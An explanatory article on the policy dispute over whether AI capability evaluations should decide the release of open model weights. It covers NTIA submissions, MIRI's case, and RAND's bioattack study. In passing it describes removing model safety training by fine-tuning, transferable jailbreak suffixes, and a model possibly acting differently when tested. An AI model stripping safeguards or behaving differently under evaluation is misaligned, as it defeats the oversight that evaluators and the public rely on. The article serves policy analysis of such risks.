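# Open-source advocates on using AI evaluations to limit the release of model weights

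## The dispute over releasing weights and the Joint Statement of October 2023

An AI developer can keep a large trained model on its own computers and sell access to it, or publish the model so that anyone can download and run it. Since 2023 governments have been asking whether developers of the most powerful models should stay free to publish them, and whether safety test results should decide this. Mozilla, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the Open Source Initiative have all defended open release, and some of them have also argued that the tests are not yet good enough to justify restrictions. In October 2023 people from all four organisations signed a joint statement that made only a general case for openness. The argument about tests came later, in 2024.

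### Weights, and why nobody can take them back

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The finished weights are easy to copy because they are just a file, usually under 256 gigabytes according to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023).

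An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. The Open Source Initiative considers an AI system open source only if anyone can use, study, change and share it, and weights alone do not allow all of that. Most models that people call open source are only open-weight.

Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware. A hospital or a bank can use it without sending records to the developer, but the developer also cannot see what a fraudster does with it. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration explains in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that this takes far less skill and computing power than training a model from scratch. Fine-tuning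 can teach a model a neglected language, but it can also remove the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Some safeguards are even easier to remove. Seger and colleagues report that deleting a single line of code removes the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

Developers cannot recall a model's weights once they have published them. A hosting site can delete its copy, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a real barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person can find a copy that somebody else kept. The French company Mistral released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point at which anyone could stop distribution. Flaws are also hard to fix after release, because a user who wants to exploit one has every reason to skip the update. Both sides of the dispute accept that release is irreversible.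 *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) says so without qualification, though it doubts the evidence that open models pose special risks.

Closed models also carry risk, because users can bypass their safeguards with clever prompts and sometimes by fine-tuning them through the developer's own interface. This is why the debate uses the term marginal risk, which means the risk that a released model adds beyond that of closed models and existing tools such as web search. Structured access is a middle option in which a developer gives vetted people some access to a model without publishing its weights.

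### How a test could decide a release

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, here mainly whether it could help someone cause serious harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023), written by a group that included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, listed nine dangerous capabilities to test for, among them cyber-offence, weapons acquisition and the ability of a model to copy itself elsewhere. It proposed using the results in a risk assessment that would inform, or even bind, decisions about training and deployment. An evaluation-based limit applies the binding version to weights, so the result determines whether the developer may publish them.

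*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) describes a case in which an official worries that a model might enable software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure. Evaluators identify the ability that those developers lack and the model would have to supply, then set the level at which it becomes dangerous. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose the missing ability is turning a publicly known software flaw into working attack code, and testers give the model fifty such flaws. Under the rule, the model's developer must keep the weights private if the model succeeds on more than ten, but may release them if it succeeds on only four.

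A model that refuses to write attack code scores zero when tested for that ability, but anyone who downloads its weights can train the refusals away. Evaluators therefore have to test the version that a capable attacker could make from it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary scheme from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call for worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning. They sort models into three zones: green for full release of the weights, yellow for staged or restricted release, and red for suspended release. They also set the danger threshold lower than for a closed model with the same abilities, because the developer cannot recall the weights after releasing them.

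Shevlane and colleagues pictured developers gradually widening access to a model as evidence of its safety accumulates. A developer that releases weights can do this only until the day of publication. After that, it cannot withdraw the weights if the model passed an evaluation by mistake, so much depends on the evaluation being right.

### The four organisations

Mozilla, known for the Firefox browser, is a non-profit foundation and a technology company. In a written submission to the US Senate's *AI Insight Forum*, its president, Mark Surman (2023), credited open source with giving the browser market real competition and pointed to Mozilla's own AI laboratory. Hugging Face is a company that hosts models, so it has a commercial stake in developers continuing to publish them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) counts more than 200,000 text-generation models on its platform.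 EleutherAI is a non-profit research group that trains models and publishes their weights, so a limit on release could restrict its own work. The Open Source Initiative is the non-profit that maintains the definition of open source software. That definition forbids licences to discriminate between users or fields of use, a principle that is hard to reconcile with any rule about who may hold a model.

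Interests of this kind do not make an argument wrong, and the other side had them too. Seger and colleagues, who favour limits, give both competitive concerns and worries about misuse as reasons why large laboratories had stopped sharing their models.

### Autumn 2023

By then, people had already taken sides. In July, Meta (2023) had published a statement supporting its open release of Llama 2, whose backers promised "visibility, scrutiny and trust". OpenAI and Anthropic offered their leading models only through interfaces they controlled. Seger and colleagues argued that some highly capable models of the near future would be too risky to release openly, at least at first, but granted that existing models arguably did not yet pose the most extreme risks.

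President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order introduced the term "dual-use foundation model" for a large general model, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. Its examples of such tasks are helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. The definition also covers a model that someone could easily modify to show such abilities (evidently a reference to fine-tuning), and it applies even if the developer has added safeguards.

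The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies to report how their dual-use models performed in red-team tests, in which testers act as adversaries and look for flaws. Until the department set its own criteria, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to report bad results to the government, but the order did not forbid anyone to publish weights.

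The order came closest to an evaluation-based limit when it gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to recommend ways of overseeing the "training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that might help people make such weapons, including requirements for safety evaluations. A separate section on published weights gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report to the president on risks, benefits and possible rules. That job went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). President Donald Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, as Özcan and colleagues record.

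The United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit in the same week as the order. It also set up an AI Safety Institute to evaluate advanced models.

### The Joint Statement

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which is fewer than 400 words long, came out at the end of October 2023. The signatories concede early on that openly available models carry risks, since malicious people can abuse them and ill-equipped developers can deploy them, but they add that the same is true of proprietary technology.

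People abuse both open and closed models, but that does not show that they abuse them equally or that the remedies are equally good. A company running a closed model can cut off an abuser, which nobody can do once the abuser has downloaded the weights. The signatories do not address this difference.

The signatories then reject as "naive at best, dangerous at worst" the idea that tight proprietary control is the only path to protection from society-scale harm. But the most careful case for limits that autumn did not depend on that idea. Seger and colleagues agreed that open-sourcing had so far brought substantial net benefits for most software and AI. They wanted to hold back only some future models, using staged release and structured access instead. Someone could agree with everything in the statement and still think that a bad test result should keep a particular set of weights private.

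The Joint Statement's central claim is that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous". It rests on the record of open source software, where outsiders find bugs and help fix them. A week later, Surman gave the Senate an example from AI, in which researchers had used open models to develop a way of testing the safety filters of chatbots, including popular proprietary ones, and had revealed a possible line of attack. Seger and colleagues cite the same experiment as a danger. The researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to generate strings of characters that make a model comply with a harmful request when added to it. The strings also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights were private.

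Both readings are fair. The disagreement is about what happens after someone finds a flaw. Seger and colleagues argue that researching a model's weaknesses takes more time and resources than finding ordinary bugs, that fixes are often complicated and hard to apply, and that nobody can make downstream users adopt them. If they are right, scrutiny of published weights still produces knowledge, but that knowledge is less likely to improve safety than it is with published code.

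They add that outside auditors could do much of their work through structured access. Defenders of openness can reply that some research into a model's inner workings needs the weights themselves. Tse and colleagues accept this point, even though they propose limits. The NTIA notes that vetted researchers could receive the weights privately. Someone would then have to select those researchers, and the developer under examination is a poor choice for that role.

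The signatories warn that rushing into "the wrong kind of regulation" can concentrate power and so hurt competition and innovation. The phrase leaves room for a right kind, and several signatories plainly wanted some regulation. They appeal to history to support the warning but give no example. Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* (2024) later gave the example of export controls on encryption in early web browsers, which Mozilla considers counterproductive.

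As for what they would do, they call for investment in approaches ranging from open source to open science, with three aims:

1. to speed up understanding of AI's capabilities, risks and harms through independent research and shared knowledge;
2. to increase public scrutiny and accountability by helping regulators adopt tools for monitoring large AI systems;
3. to lower the barriers for new companies and groups that want to build AI responsibly.

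The statement closes by calling openness "an antidote, not a poison". Surman (2026) was still using the word "antidote" in June 2026, by then applying it to open AI built by a coalition of middle powers.

The signatories are individuals, most listed with an affiliation. They include Surman, Mitchell Baker and several colleagues from Mozilla; Julien Chaumond and Yacine Jernite from Hugging Face; Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron from EleutherAI; and Stefano Maffulli from the Open Source Initiative. Yann LeCun of Meta and Arthur Mensch of Mistral, whose companies publish weights, also signed, as did the security expert Bruce Schneier and the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa. On 16 December 2025 Mozilla's page showed 1,821 signatures.

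The statement does not mention evaluations. Its signatories take no position on whether capability tests are reliable or whether a test result should decide a release. They say they hold different views on how open source AI should be "managed and released". In May 2024, Mozilla described that range of views, with some people in the field favouring staged releases and others wanting every part of an AI system to be as open as possible. The 1,821 signatures therefore do not show that the signatories opposed evaluation-based limits. The argument that the tests are immature came later, in responses to the NTIA's consultation in March 2024.

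### What Mozilla wanted in place of tight control

Surman and Camille François gave a fuller account of the alternative in *A Third Way on AI*, a post Mozilla published on 7 November 2023. François, of Columbia University, was the first name on the Joint Statement. The two propose three levers: well-designed regulation, open markets and open source. They say regulation should protect people from harm and hold companies accountable when they cause it. They praise the executive order for balancing present harms against more speculative ones, and they welcome its consultation on published weights. They are less pleased with the ideas that dominated the UK summit, and object to its focus on self-regulation by AI companies, "which isn't really governance at all", and to hints that governments might license large language models.

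Much of their argument is economic. Surman and François argue that a handful of companies decide who may use AI and who benefits from it, so they want governments to enforce existing competition law and to act before dominant firms buy up or shut down their rivals. Small developers need building blocks they can obtain without those firms' permission, and open models provide them. A licence requirement would instead make a few dominant companies the gatekeepers of AI, as Surman told the senators the next day. This is a serious objection to licensing every large model. It has less force against a limit like the one Tse and colleagues propose, which applies only to the few models at the frontier, because most small developers would never be subject to it.

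Surman and François discuss release only briefly in the post. They see proposals to shut down open source AI out of fear of existential risk as a major threat, and ask instead for "new approaches focused on responsible release". Surman goes a little further in his Senate submission. He wrote that open source developers should not escape oversight or binding rules, and that requiring every project, open or closed, to meet "minimum criteria of responsible release" is different from effectively banning open source over hypothetical harms. He did not specify those criteria or say whether a model that did alarmingly well on a test of dangerous abilities would fail them.

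## The case put to the US government in March 2024

NTIA opened the consultation on 21 February 2024 with a request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It contained about forty questions, and the public had until 27 March to reply. One question was which model evaluations, if any, could help determine the risks or benefits of publishing a model's weights. Another was whether the computing power used in training, with a cut-off such as the executive order's 10²⁶ operations, would remain a useful measure of risk.

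On 5 April NTIA (2024) announced that it had received 332 written comments. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* gives the number as 362, without explaining the difference. Most of the comments it summarises favour open release. The Future Society, a non-profit, also worried about overly restrictive rules, but it asked the government to set risk thresholds and safety measures that correspond to evaluation outcomes, which comes close to an evaluation-based limit. Hugging Face argued that evaluations could not yet support such a limit.

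### Hugging Face on the state of the tests

In its answer to question 8b, on computing power, Hugging Face wrote that no single variable, including computing power, gives robust insight into what a model can do. It said that evaluations, which test a model directly, should eventually play a major role in governing foundation models, but considered them "not currently mature or robust enough to serve this purpose". It explained why in other answers.

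Hugging Face called the evaluation of specific risks an open research area and pointed out that researchers criticise widely used benchmarks, for both risk and performance, as insufficient or even misleading. It cited a study of dialect prejudice, in which language models judged people's character, employability and criminality differently depending on their dialect. Only asking a model directly about race can miss this bias. Contamination is another problem, because a model that has seen the test questions during training gets a score that reflects memory as well as ability. When Hugging Face later replaced its public ranking of language models, it reported in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* that some newer models showed signs of contamination and that several of the old benchmarks had become too easy.

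Hugging Face also argued that scores depend on small details of how someone runs a test. It had documented an example of this on that ranking in 2023.

### One benchmark, three scores

The benchmark was Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA model scored much lower on the ranking than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the test code. Hugging Face ran the three programs in use on the same models: the original from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, Stanford's HELM, and EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness, which the ranking used. The table gives the share of correct answers for four of the models.

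| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |

The programs worded the prompt slightly differently. One, for example, left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices". They also scored answers differently. The original code compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D and takes the highest, even if some other word is more probable than all four. HELM scores what the model writes next, so a model that writes some other word gets no point. The Harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, letter and text together.

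LLaMA-65B scored almost 15 percentage points lower under the Harness than under the other two programs, which put it behind Falcon-40B. GPT-NeoX-20B, which did little better than guessing under the other two, scored seven points higher under the Harness.

If a regulator had required any model scoring above 0.5 on MMLU to stay private, Falcon-40B would have had to stay private whichever program the regulator used. (The cut-off is invented, and MMLU does not test for dangerous abilities.) LLaMA-65B could have been released if the regulator used the Harness, even though it scored higher than Falcon-40B on the other two programs.

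This fault was easy to fix. While Hugging Face was still writing its post, volunteers updated the Harness so that its results matched those of the original code. A government could also require everyone to use the same program. Without such a rule, the problem persisted. In May 2024, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) still listed developers' non-standard prompts among the reasons published MMLU scores were hard to compare.

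Requiring one program makes scores comparable, but someone still has to choose the program that measures ability best. Hugging Face considered choosing the program with the highest average score, to draw out as much of the models' ability as possible, but worried that this might make weak models look better than they are. That objection is fair for a ranking but matters less for a safety test, where the regulator wants to know the most a model can do.

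MMLU is also an easy case, because each question has one correct answer and a computer can mark it. A test of whether a model helps a novice plan a cyberattack involves many more choices, such as which tools the model gets, how many attempts it may make and who judges the result, so its scores probably depend even more on the set-up. Hugging Face did not show this, however, because the flawed tests it cited measure general performance, bias and similar properties, not help with weapons or cyberattacks.

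### Incentives, changing models and context

Hugging Face also objected to developers testing their own models. Developers choose the metric and the framing, and some report results for a different version of the model from the one in their product. The company wrote that their evaluations may underplay a model's harms, often unintentionally. An evaluation-based limit would make this worse, because a developer who wants to publish weights needs a low score on dangerous abilities and can get one by not looking very hard for them. But this is a reason to have someone else run the tests, and a government could make that a condition of the limit.

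Outside testers have difficulty with closed models because they usually have to use the developer's interface. The developer can change the model at any time, and may edit users' prompts without giving testers enough detail to account for the edits. Companies that build on closed models also complained that frequent changes made it hard to keep their own products stable, in interviews by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil liberties group known as CDT.

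This is a good argument against trusting outside tests of hosted models, but a very weak one against testing weights before publication, because those weights are a fixed file. Hugging Face itself explained that comparing hashes, short codes computed from the files, can verify whether two models are identical. Other people can fine-tune the published weights to make a different model, but the company did not raise this in its case against the tests.

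Its last reason was that evaluations on their own can miss social dynamics and the context in which people use a model. This argument is most convincing for harms such as harassment, where the same ability to write insulting text can help an abuser or a researcher building a filter. It is weaker for abilities that few people have a legitimate reason to want, such as designing a pathogen.

Hugging Face said that its past decisions on moderating the models it hosted had depended on evaluations, along with the type of model, the design process, the choice of training data and the documentation. It had limited the use of GPT-4chan, a model whose training made it produce a disproportionate amount of harassing text, and had acted against models trained to imitate a person's voice or likeness without consent. It also wrote that results from reliable methods, together with design decisions, can determine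 whether a model should be used at all. It therefore held that test results should not decide a release by themselves, and that current tests were too weak to be even a major factor. It did not say what standard a test would have to meet to count as mature.

Some who were not defending open release also doubted the tests. MIRI, a research institute that fears catastrophe from advanced AI, wrote in its *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024) that no reliable method can rule out unexpected capabilities in a trained model.

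### Voluntary reports and open weights

Hugging Face recommended starting with a voluntary reporting framework instead of hard thresholds. Developers would disclose which replicable evaluations they had run across a range of risks. The company preferred this to disclosure of red-team results, which the executive order already required from developers above its computing threshold. One argument for this preference is that anyone with access can repeat a replicable test, while the outcome of red-teaming depends on who attacked the model and for how long. The drawback is contamination, since public test questions can end up in the next model's training data.

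Hugging Face did want some binding rules. It called for robust transparency requirements for all commercial products and extra scrutiny, including security audits, of models that run on very large cloud capacity. Other obligations would depend on how and where someone uses a model. This approach works for a product such as a medical chatbot, but it is harder to apply to published weights, which have no particular use until somebody downloads them. Hugging Face also asked the government to invest much more in evaluation and to put one organisation in charge of metrics and standards, suggesting the National Institute of Standards and Technology for the role.

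Hugging Face then argued that better tests depend on open weights. Some evaluations need more access than a chat window provides. Measuring a model's energy use means running it on controlled hardware, and checking what it has memorised can require access to its internal calculations. Open weights also make new tests cheaper to develop, because researchers have to run many variations before a test works. Hugging Face had developed tests for bias in image generators on open models and then applied them to commercial ones. It concluded that robust evaluation needs open-weight models "substantially similar" to those in commercial products.

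If that is right, a limit on publishing weights would slow the research needed to make the limit reliable. But the argument requires only that testers have the weights, and Hugging Face's same submission described how they could get them without the weights being published to everyone. It wrote that breadth of access does not depend on scale. An independent organisation can admit researchers with a well-motivated project, and the company's own gated repositories let a developer decide who may download a model, under a legal agreement not to pass it on. Hugging Face said such repositories "can conveniently balance" easy access for legitimate researchers with limited release.

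NTIA quotes two other respondents, the research organisation RAND and Anthony Barrett, who made much the same case for structured access as Seger and colleagues had in 2023.

Gated access has drawbacks besides the problem of who selects the researchers. A student who doesn't belong to a known institution may never get access, and people who agree not to share a file can still share it. Hugging Face noted that the more secure option, in which researchers work on the model inside a closed computing environment, takes a lot of staff time and computing power. The need for better tests is still a reason to give many outsiders access to powerful models and to keep a good supply of ordinary models open, but it does not show that developers must publish the weights of every frontier model.

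### What the other three organisations argued

These arguments cannot be credited to the four organisations jointly. According to the Open Source Initiative's summary, EleutherAI called restrictions on open-weight models a costly intervention with comparatively little benefit. It also argued, according to the summary, that open models let people close to the point of use control what a model does, study its behaviour and search the training data for signs that it is unsafe for their purpose. The passages NTIA quotes from EleutherAI's comment concern safety research. In one, EleutherAI recalls that Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, investigating how much language models memorise, had written that the work "would not have been possible" without its release of the GPT-Neo models and their training data. In each case EleutherAI's point is that restrictions would sacrifice a great deal, which holds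 however good the tests are. Neither the summary nor the quotations include the argument that tests are too immature to justify limits, although EleutherAI, as the maker of the Harness, knew the weaknesses of benchmarks at first hand.

The Open Source Initiative was focused on a different problem, as it was still working out what "open source AI" should mean. In *OSI's Response to NTIA AI Models RFC*, it called a recognised definition fundamental to effective policy and also described the social benefits of open models.

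According to its own summary (Mozilla, 2024), Mozilla argued in its own comment that openness helps competition, advances science and makes independent scrutiny easier. It also said it would answer claims about "unknown unknown" security risks. A line NTIA quotes from the comment suggests its answer was that much is also unknown about the benefits of AI, and that policymakers must not ignore this.

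All three also signed a joint letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, which Mozilla had drafted with CDT. Hugging Face did not sign it. The letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), is dated 25 March and lists 23 organisations and 24 academics as signatories. They worried most about export controls on model weights, which the Commerce Department was reportedly considering. They argued that broad controls could harm the economy and safety research, might not work, and might violate constitutional free speech protections, since US courts have treated source code as expression.

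They conceded more than the Joint Statement had. They did not claim that openness is always beneficial, and accepted that it may sometimes make risks worse. They also asked the government to work with the open source community on "better standards for testing and releasing open models", which implies that they saw a role for tests in decisions about release. But they demanded clear evidence of marginal risk before any restriction.

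### What marginal risk asks of the evidence

Researchers from Stanford and Princeton also urged NTIA to consider marginal risk, in a comment published by Stanford HAI (2024). Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues had set out how to assess it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which the joint letter cites. Their framework has six steps:

1. identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how;
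2. establish how large the risk already is without open models;
3. establish which defences already exist;
4. show how much an open model adds to the risk, given those defences;
5. consider how easily society could defend itself against the addition;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

The joint letter used disinformation as an example. Showing that an open model can produce convincing fake photographs is not enough, because a propagandist can already make them with Photoshop or a closed image generator. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had argued elsewhere that the cost of making disinformation is not what holds such campaigns back. If so, limiting the release of weights would do little to prevent them, even if open models make fakes cheaper. For biological weapons, the letter's signatories pointed to stricter screening of customers who order biological sequences, which would not require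 restricting models.

The framework does not always support openness. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to non-consensual intimate images and found that open models had clearly added to the harm. Hugging Face called such images the most serious and pressing risk of new foundation models. Yet the models behind this risk, the best-documented marginal risk, were too small for the executive order to cover. Its definition of a dual-use model starts at tens of billions of parameters, while the largest version of Stable Diffusion at the time had about three billion, as NTIA notes.

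Marginal risk also changes over time. Hugging Face wrote that an open model is riskier than one behind an interface when the misuse needs fine-tuning that the interface does not offer, software could easily recognise the malicious content, and the closed model's safeguards withstand simple evasion. In early 2024 people could often get around those safeguards, so closing a model added little safety. As closed developers improve their safeguards, the same open model adds more risk by comparison. Marginal risk can also stay low while the total danger grows, because the baseline can rise. If closed models with weak safeguards become more dangerous each year, an open model that only matches them has a low marginal risk.

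For the most serious threats, the fourth step requires an experiment in which researchers give one group of people an open model, give a comparable group only a search engine or a closed model, and measure how much further the first group gets with a dangerous task. Few such studies had been done. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told the consultation, in a passage NTIA quotes, that no study had yet measured how much a model deliberately trained on virology literature would help someone develop a biological weapon.

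Such an experiment is itself a capability evaluation, and Hugging Face held that evaluation methods were not yet good enough to produce clear evidence. The joint letter's signatories wanted such evidence before the government restricted anything. Anyone who holds both positions must therefore oppose restrictions on the most capable models until evaluation improves, however dangerous those models are. To avoid this problem, Johns Hopkins wanted the government to have export controls on weights ready in case they became necessary, though it did not ask for them to be imposed in 2024.

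## The opposite conclusion from the same doubt, and the government's answer of July 2024

Hugging Face doubted the tests and concluded that their results should not yet determine whether a model's weights are released. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) doubted them at least as much, but wanted the weights of powerful future models kept private. In its submission of 27 March, MIRI (2024) argued that a developer should publish weights only if "one can be confident that this will not cause significant harm".

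### Why MIRI distrusts a clean result

A test shows what the testers managed to get out of a model. Other people may later get more out of it with better prompts, software that lets the model use tools, or fine-tuning. Once the weights are public, anyone can keep trying for years. MIRI therefore thinks a clean result on the day of release is weak evidence of what the same weights will make possible later.

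MIRI listed three questions that a developer would have to answer rigorously before anyone could trust a clean result:

1. Did the tests draw out everything the model can do?
2. Do the practice tasks measure the dangerous ability itself?
3. Do the tests cover every way in which the model could cause unacceptable harm?

It thought the safety frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI still relied on a lot of guesswork about these matters. It also worried that a model might recognise that it was being tested and behave differently, and pointed to an early sign of this in Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

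MIRI did describe a test that could clear a model of misuse risk. An evaluator uses every feasible enhancement to try to get meaningful help from the model with a task such as developing a biological weapon. If the evaluator fails, and has good reason to think the attempt drew out the model's full abilities, the model may count as safe. But elsewhere in the submission, MIRI wrote that such confidence is not currently feasible and that fine-tuning would probably undo it anyway. Taken strictly, MIRI's position rules out publishing any model powerful enough to worry about.

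However, MIRI thought the models of early 2024 were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe, and it saw their value to outside researchers as a reason to make them more open. It did not explain how it could be fairly sure they were too weak if no test can rule out hidden abilities. Presumably it was judging from their general weakness, which is reasonable, but a developer could make the same kind of judgement about the next model.

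Like MIRI, the Center for AI Policy wanted limits. Its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended keeping the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available and improving forecasts of when highly capable AI might arrive.

### Who has to prove what

MIRI and Hugging Face agree that no existing test can give reliable assurance about a model. While the tests are weak, neither the government nor the developer can prove much, so whoever has the burden of proof loses, and release policy depends on who that is. The signatories of the joint letter of March 2024 wanted the government to show a marginal risk before it restricted anything. MIRI wanted the developer to show safety before publishing, because developers "should not be allowed to impose extreme risks onto the non-consenting public".

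The advocates' demand for evidence is easier to meet than MIRI's, at least in principle. Even a crude test can sometimes show that a model has a dangerous ability, because testers need to draw it out only once. Showing that the model lacks the ability is harder, because they have to rule out every method of drawing it out, including methods nobody has invented. The advocates' demand is still hard to meet, because a high score on a practice task does not prove that anyone could do harm in the real world.

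MIRI puts the burden on developers mainly because release is irreversible. A government that wrongly delays a harmless model can allow it six months later, but it cannot take back a dangerous model once the weights are out. This is a strong reason for caution when the possible harm is very large. The advocates can answer that keeping weights closed also does lasting damage, since some research never happens and some companies never start. They can add that waiting until the tests are good enough has no end date, because MIRI named no method that would meet its standard.

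Closure may also achieve less than MIRI hoped. NTIA later noted that if other countries able to develop such models do not restrict them too, the risks will persist whatever the United States does. MIRI itself estimated that the computing power needed to train an equally capable model halves about every eight months. The requirement would then fall by a factor of 64 in four years, and many more developers could afford to train and publish such a model. MIRI concluded that regulators must be able to lower computing thresholds quickly. One could also conclude that a limit on weights mostly delays the spread of such models, and that the delay helps only if somebody uses it to prepare.

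MIRI and Hugging Face agreed more about the drawbacks of withholding weights than their conclusions suggest. MIRI acknowledged that open access lets far more outsiders study how models work and how to make them safer. It proposed that the government fund limited access to the internals of powerful models, for example through the National AI Research Resource, a public programme that gives researchers computing power and other tools. Hugging Face had described similar arrangements. But MIRI treated them as a substitute for publishing the weights, while Hugging Face thought good evaluation needed open-weight models similar to the commercial ones.

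### Safeguards tied to the result

The Future Society's request for safeguards tied to evaluation results falls between these positions. According to the Open Source Initiative's summary, the group wanted risk categories such as "high-risk" and "unacceptable-risk". It worried that strict rules would concentrate the market, and that weak competition would then stifle efforts to make AI more transparent and accountable. It also feared that governments would find it harder to monitor the risks that had led them to write the rules.

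The AI Policy and Governance Working Group (2024), based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, recommended "precautionary friction" (small delays and tests in proportion to the risk of a release) rather than wholesale restrictions.

Graded safeguards reduce the harm from some of a test's mistakes, although they do not make the test more accurate. If a worrying score leads to three months of further testing, a harmless model with a bad score is delayed by three months. Under a rule that forbids publication, its weights might never be released. The opposite mistake is as harmful as before, because a dangerous model that scores well still gets published.

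### What an imperfect test is worth

Some invented figures help show how good a test should be before a government uses it. Suppose developers want to publish 100 models, of which 2 are dangerous and 98 harmless. The test catches 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones. On average it blocks 1.4 dangerous models and 19.6 harmless ones, and lets 0.6 dangerous models through.

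The test may be worth using even though 14 of every 15 models it blocks are harmless. That depends on how bad a dangerous release is compared with a wrongful block. Free release leads to 2 dangerous releases, while using the test leads to 0.6 dangerous releases and 19.6 wrongful blocks. The test therefore prevents 1.4 dangerous releases in exchange for 19.6 wrongful blocks, and it is better than free release if one dangerous release is more than 19.6 ÷ 1.4 = 14 times as bad as one wrongful block.

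A total ban also prevents the remaining 0.6 dangerous releases, but it blocks another 78.4 harmless models. It is better than the test only if a dangerous release does more than about 131 times (78.4 ÷ 0.6) as much harm as a wrongful block. The table shows the total harm from each policy for three values of that ratio, counting the harm from one wrongful block as 1.

| Cost of one dangerous release | Free release | Test decides | Total ban |
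|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 25.6 | 98 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.6 | 98 |
| 200 | 400 | 139.6 | 98 |

The same imperfect test can be too strict, about right or too lenient, depending on the stakes. It is too strict if the worst that can happen is a leaked password generator. If a dangerous release could start a pandemic, MIRI would say that an expected 0.6 dangerous releases is far too many.

Rejecting the test does not always favour openness either. Without it, a government has to choose between allowing every release and banning them all, and the ban does less harm if a dangerous release is more than 49 times as harmful as a wrongful block. If it is 60 times as harmful, persuading the government that the test is too immature to use gives it a reason to ban all 100 models.

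Accuracy still matters. If the test flagged dangerous models no more often than harmless ones, one of the two simple policies would always do at least as well. The better the test separates dangerous models from harmless ones, the wider the range of stakes over which it is worth using. Hugging Face's doubts therefore matter most if they mean that nobody knows the error rates at all, because then nobody can work out where that range begins and ends. The example also leaves out developers who train a model to do badly on the test.

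### RAND's experiment on biological attacks

Governments had little real evidence to replace such figures. In one of the few experiments, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) tested whether access to a language model helped people plan a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. This is the comparison needed to assess marginal risk. RAND published the results in January as *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*.

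Twelve teams of three played the attackers in four scenarios, with a doomsday cult in one and a private military company in another. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two unnamed models from summer 2023. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with at most 80 hours of work per person. Four experts in biology and four in security scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The researchers combined the biological and operational scores with a geometric mean so that clever logistics could not make up for hopeless biology.

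The teams with a model averaged 3.30 points, and the teams without one averaged 3.52. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64), and none of the plans was good enough to carry out. Mouton and colleagues concluded that these models could not help with planning such an attack.

But with only twelve teams, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The published scores give a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, raised the same concern about the small number of data points and objected that RAND had not named the models. He also thought the publicity had overstated the result, since RAND had tested planning and not the laboratory work that would follow.

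The experiment gives even less information about open weights. One of the models refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. A team with an open-weight model could have removed such refusals and might have done better. The other model answered more readily and its teams did no better, which is some evidence against that possibility, but nobody in the experiment had a model fine-tuned for the task.

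RAND also added three teams outside the main comparison. Two, with little experience of either biology or language models, produced the worst and third-worst plans of all fifteen. RAND had no similar team working without a model, so this result does not show whether the models helped these novices, the group that most worried the drafters of the executive order. The third team, made up of experts in getting round safeguards, received the highest score, 5.24. Judging by its chat records, the team owed this mainly to careful reading of the scientific literature. But only four experts scored its plan, and they did so without the formal discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a model.

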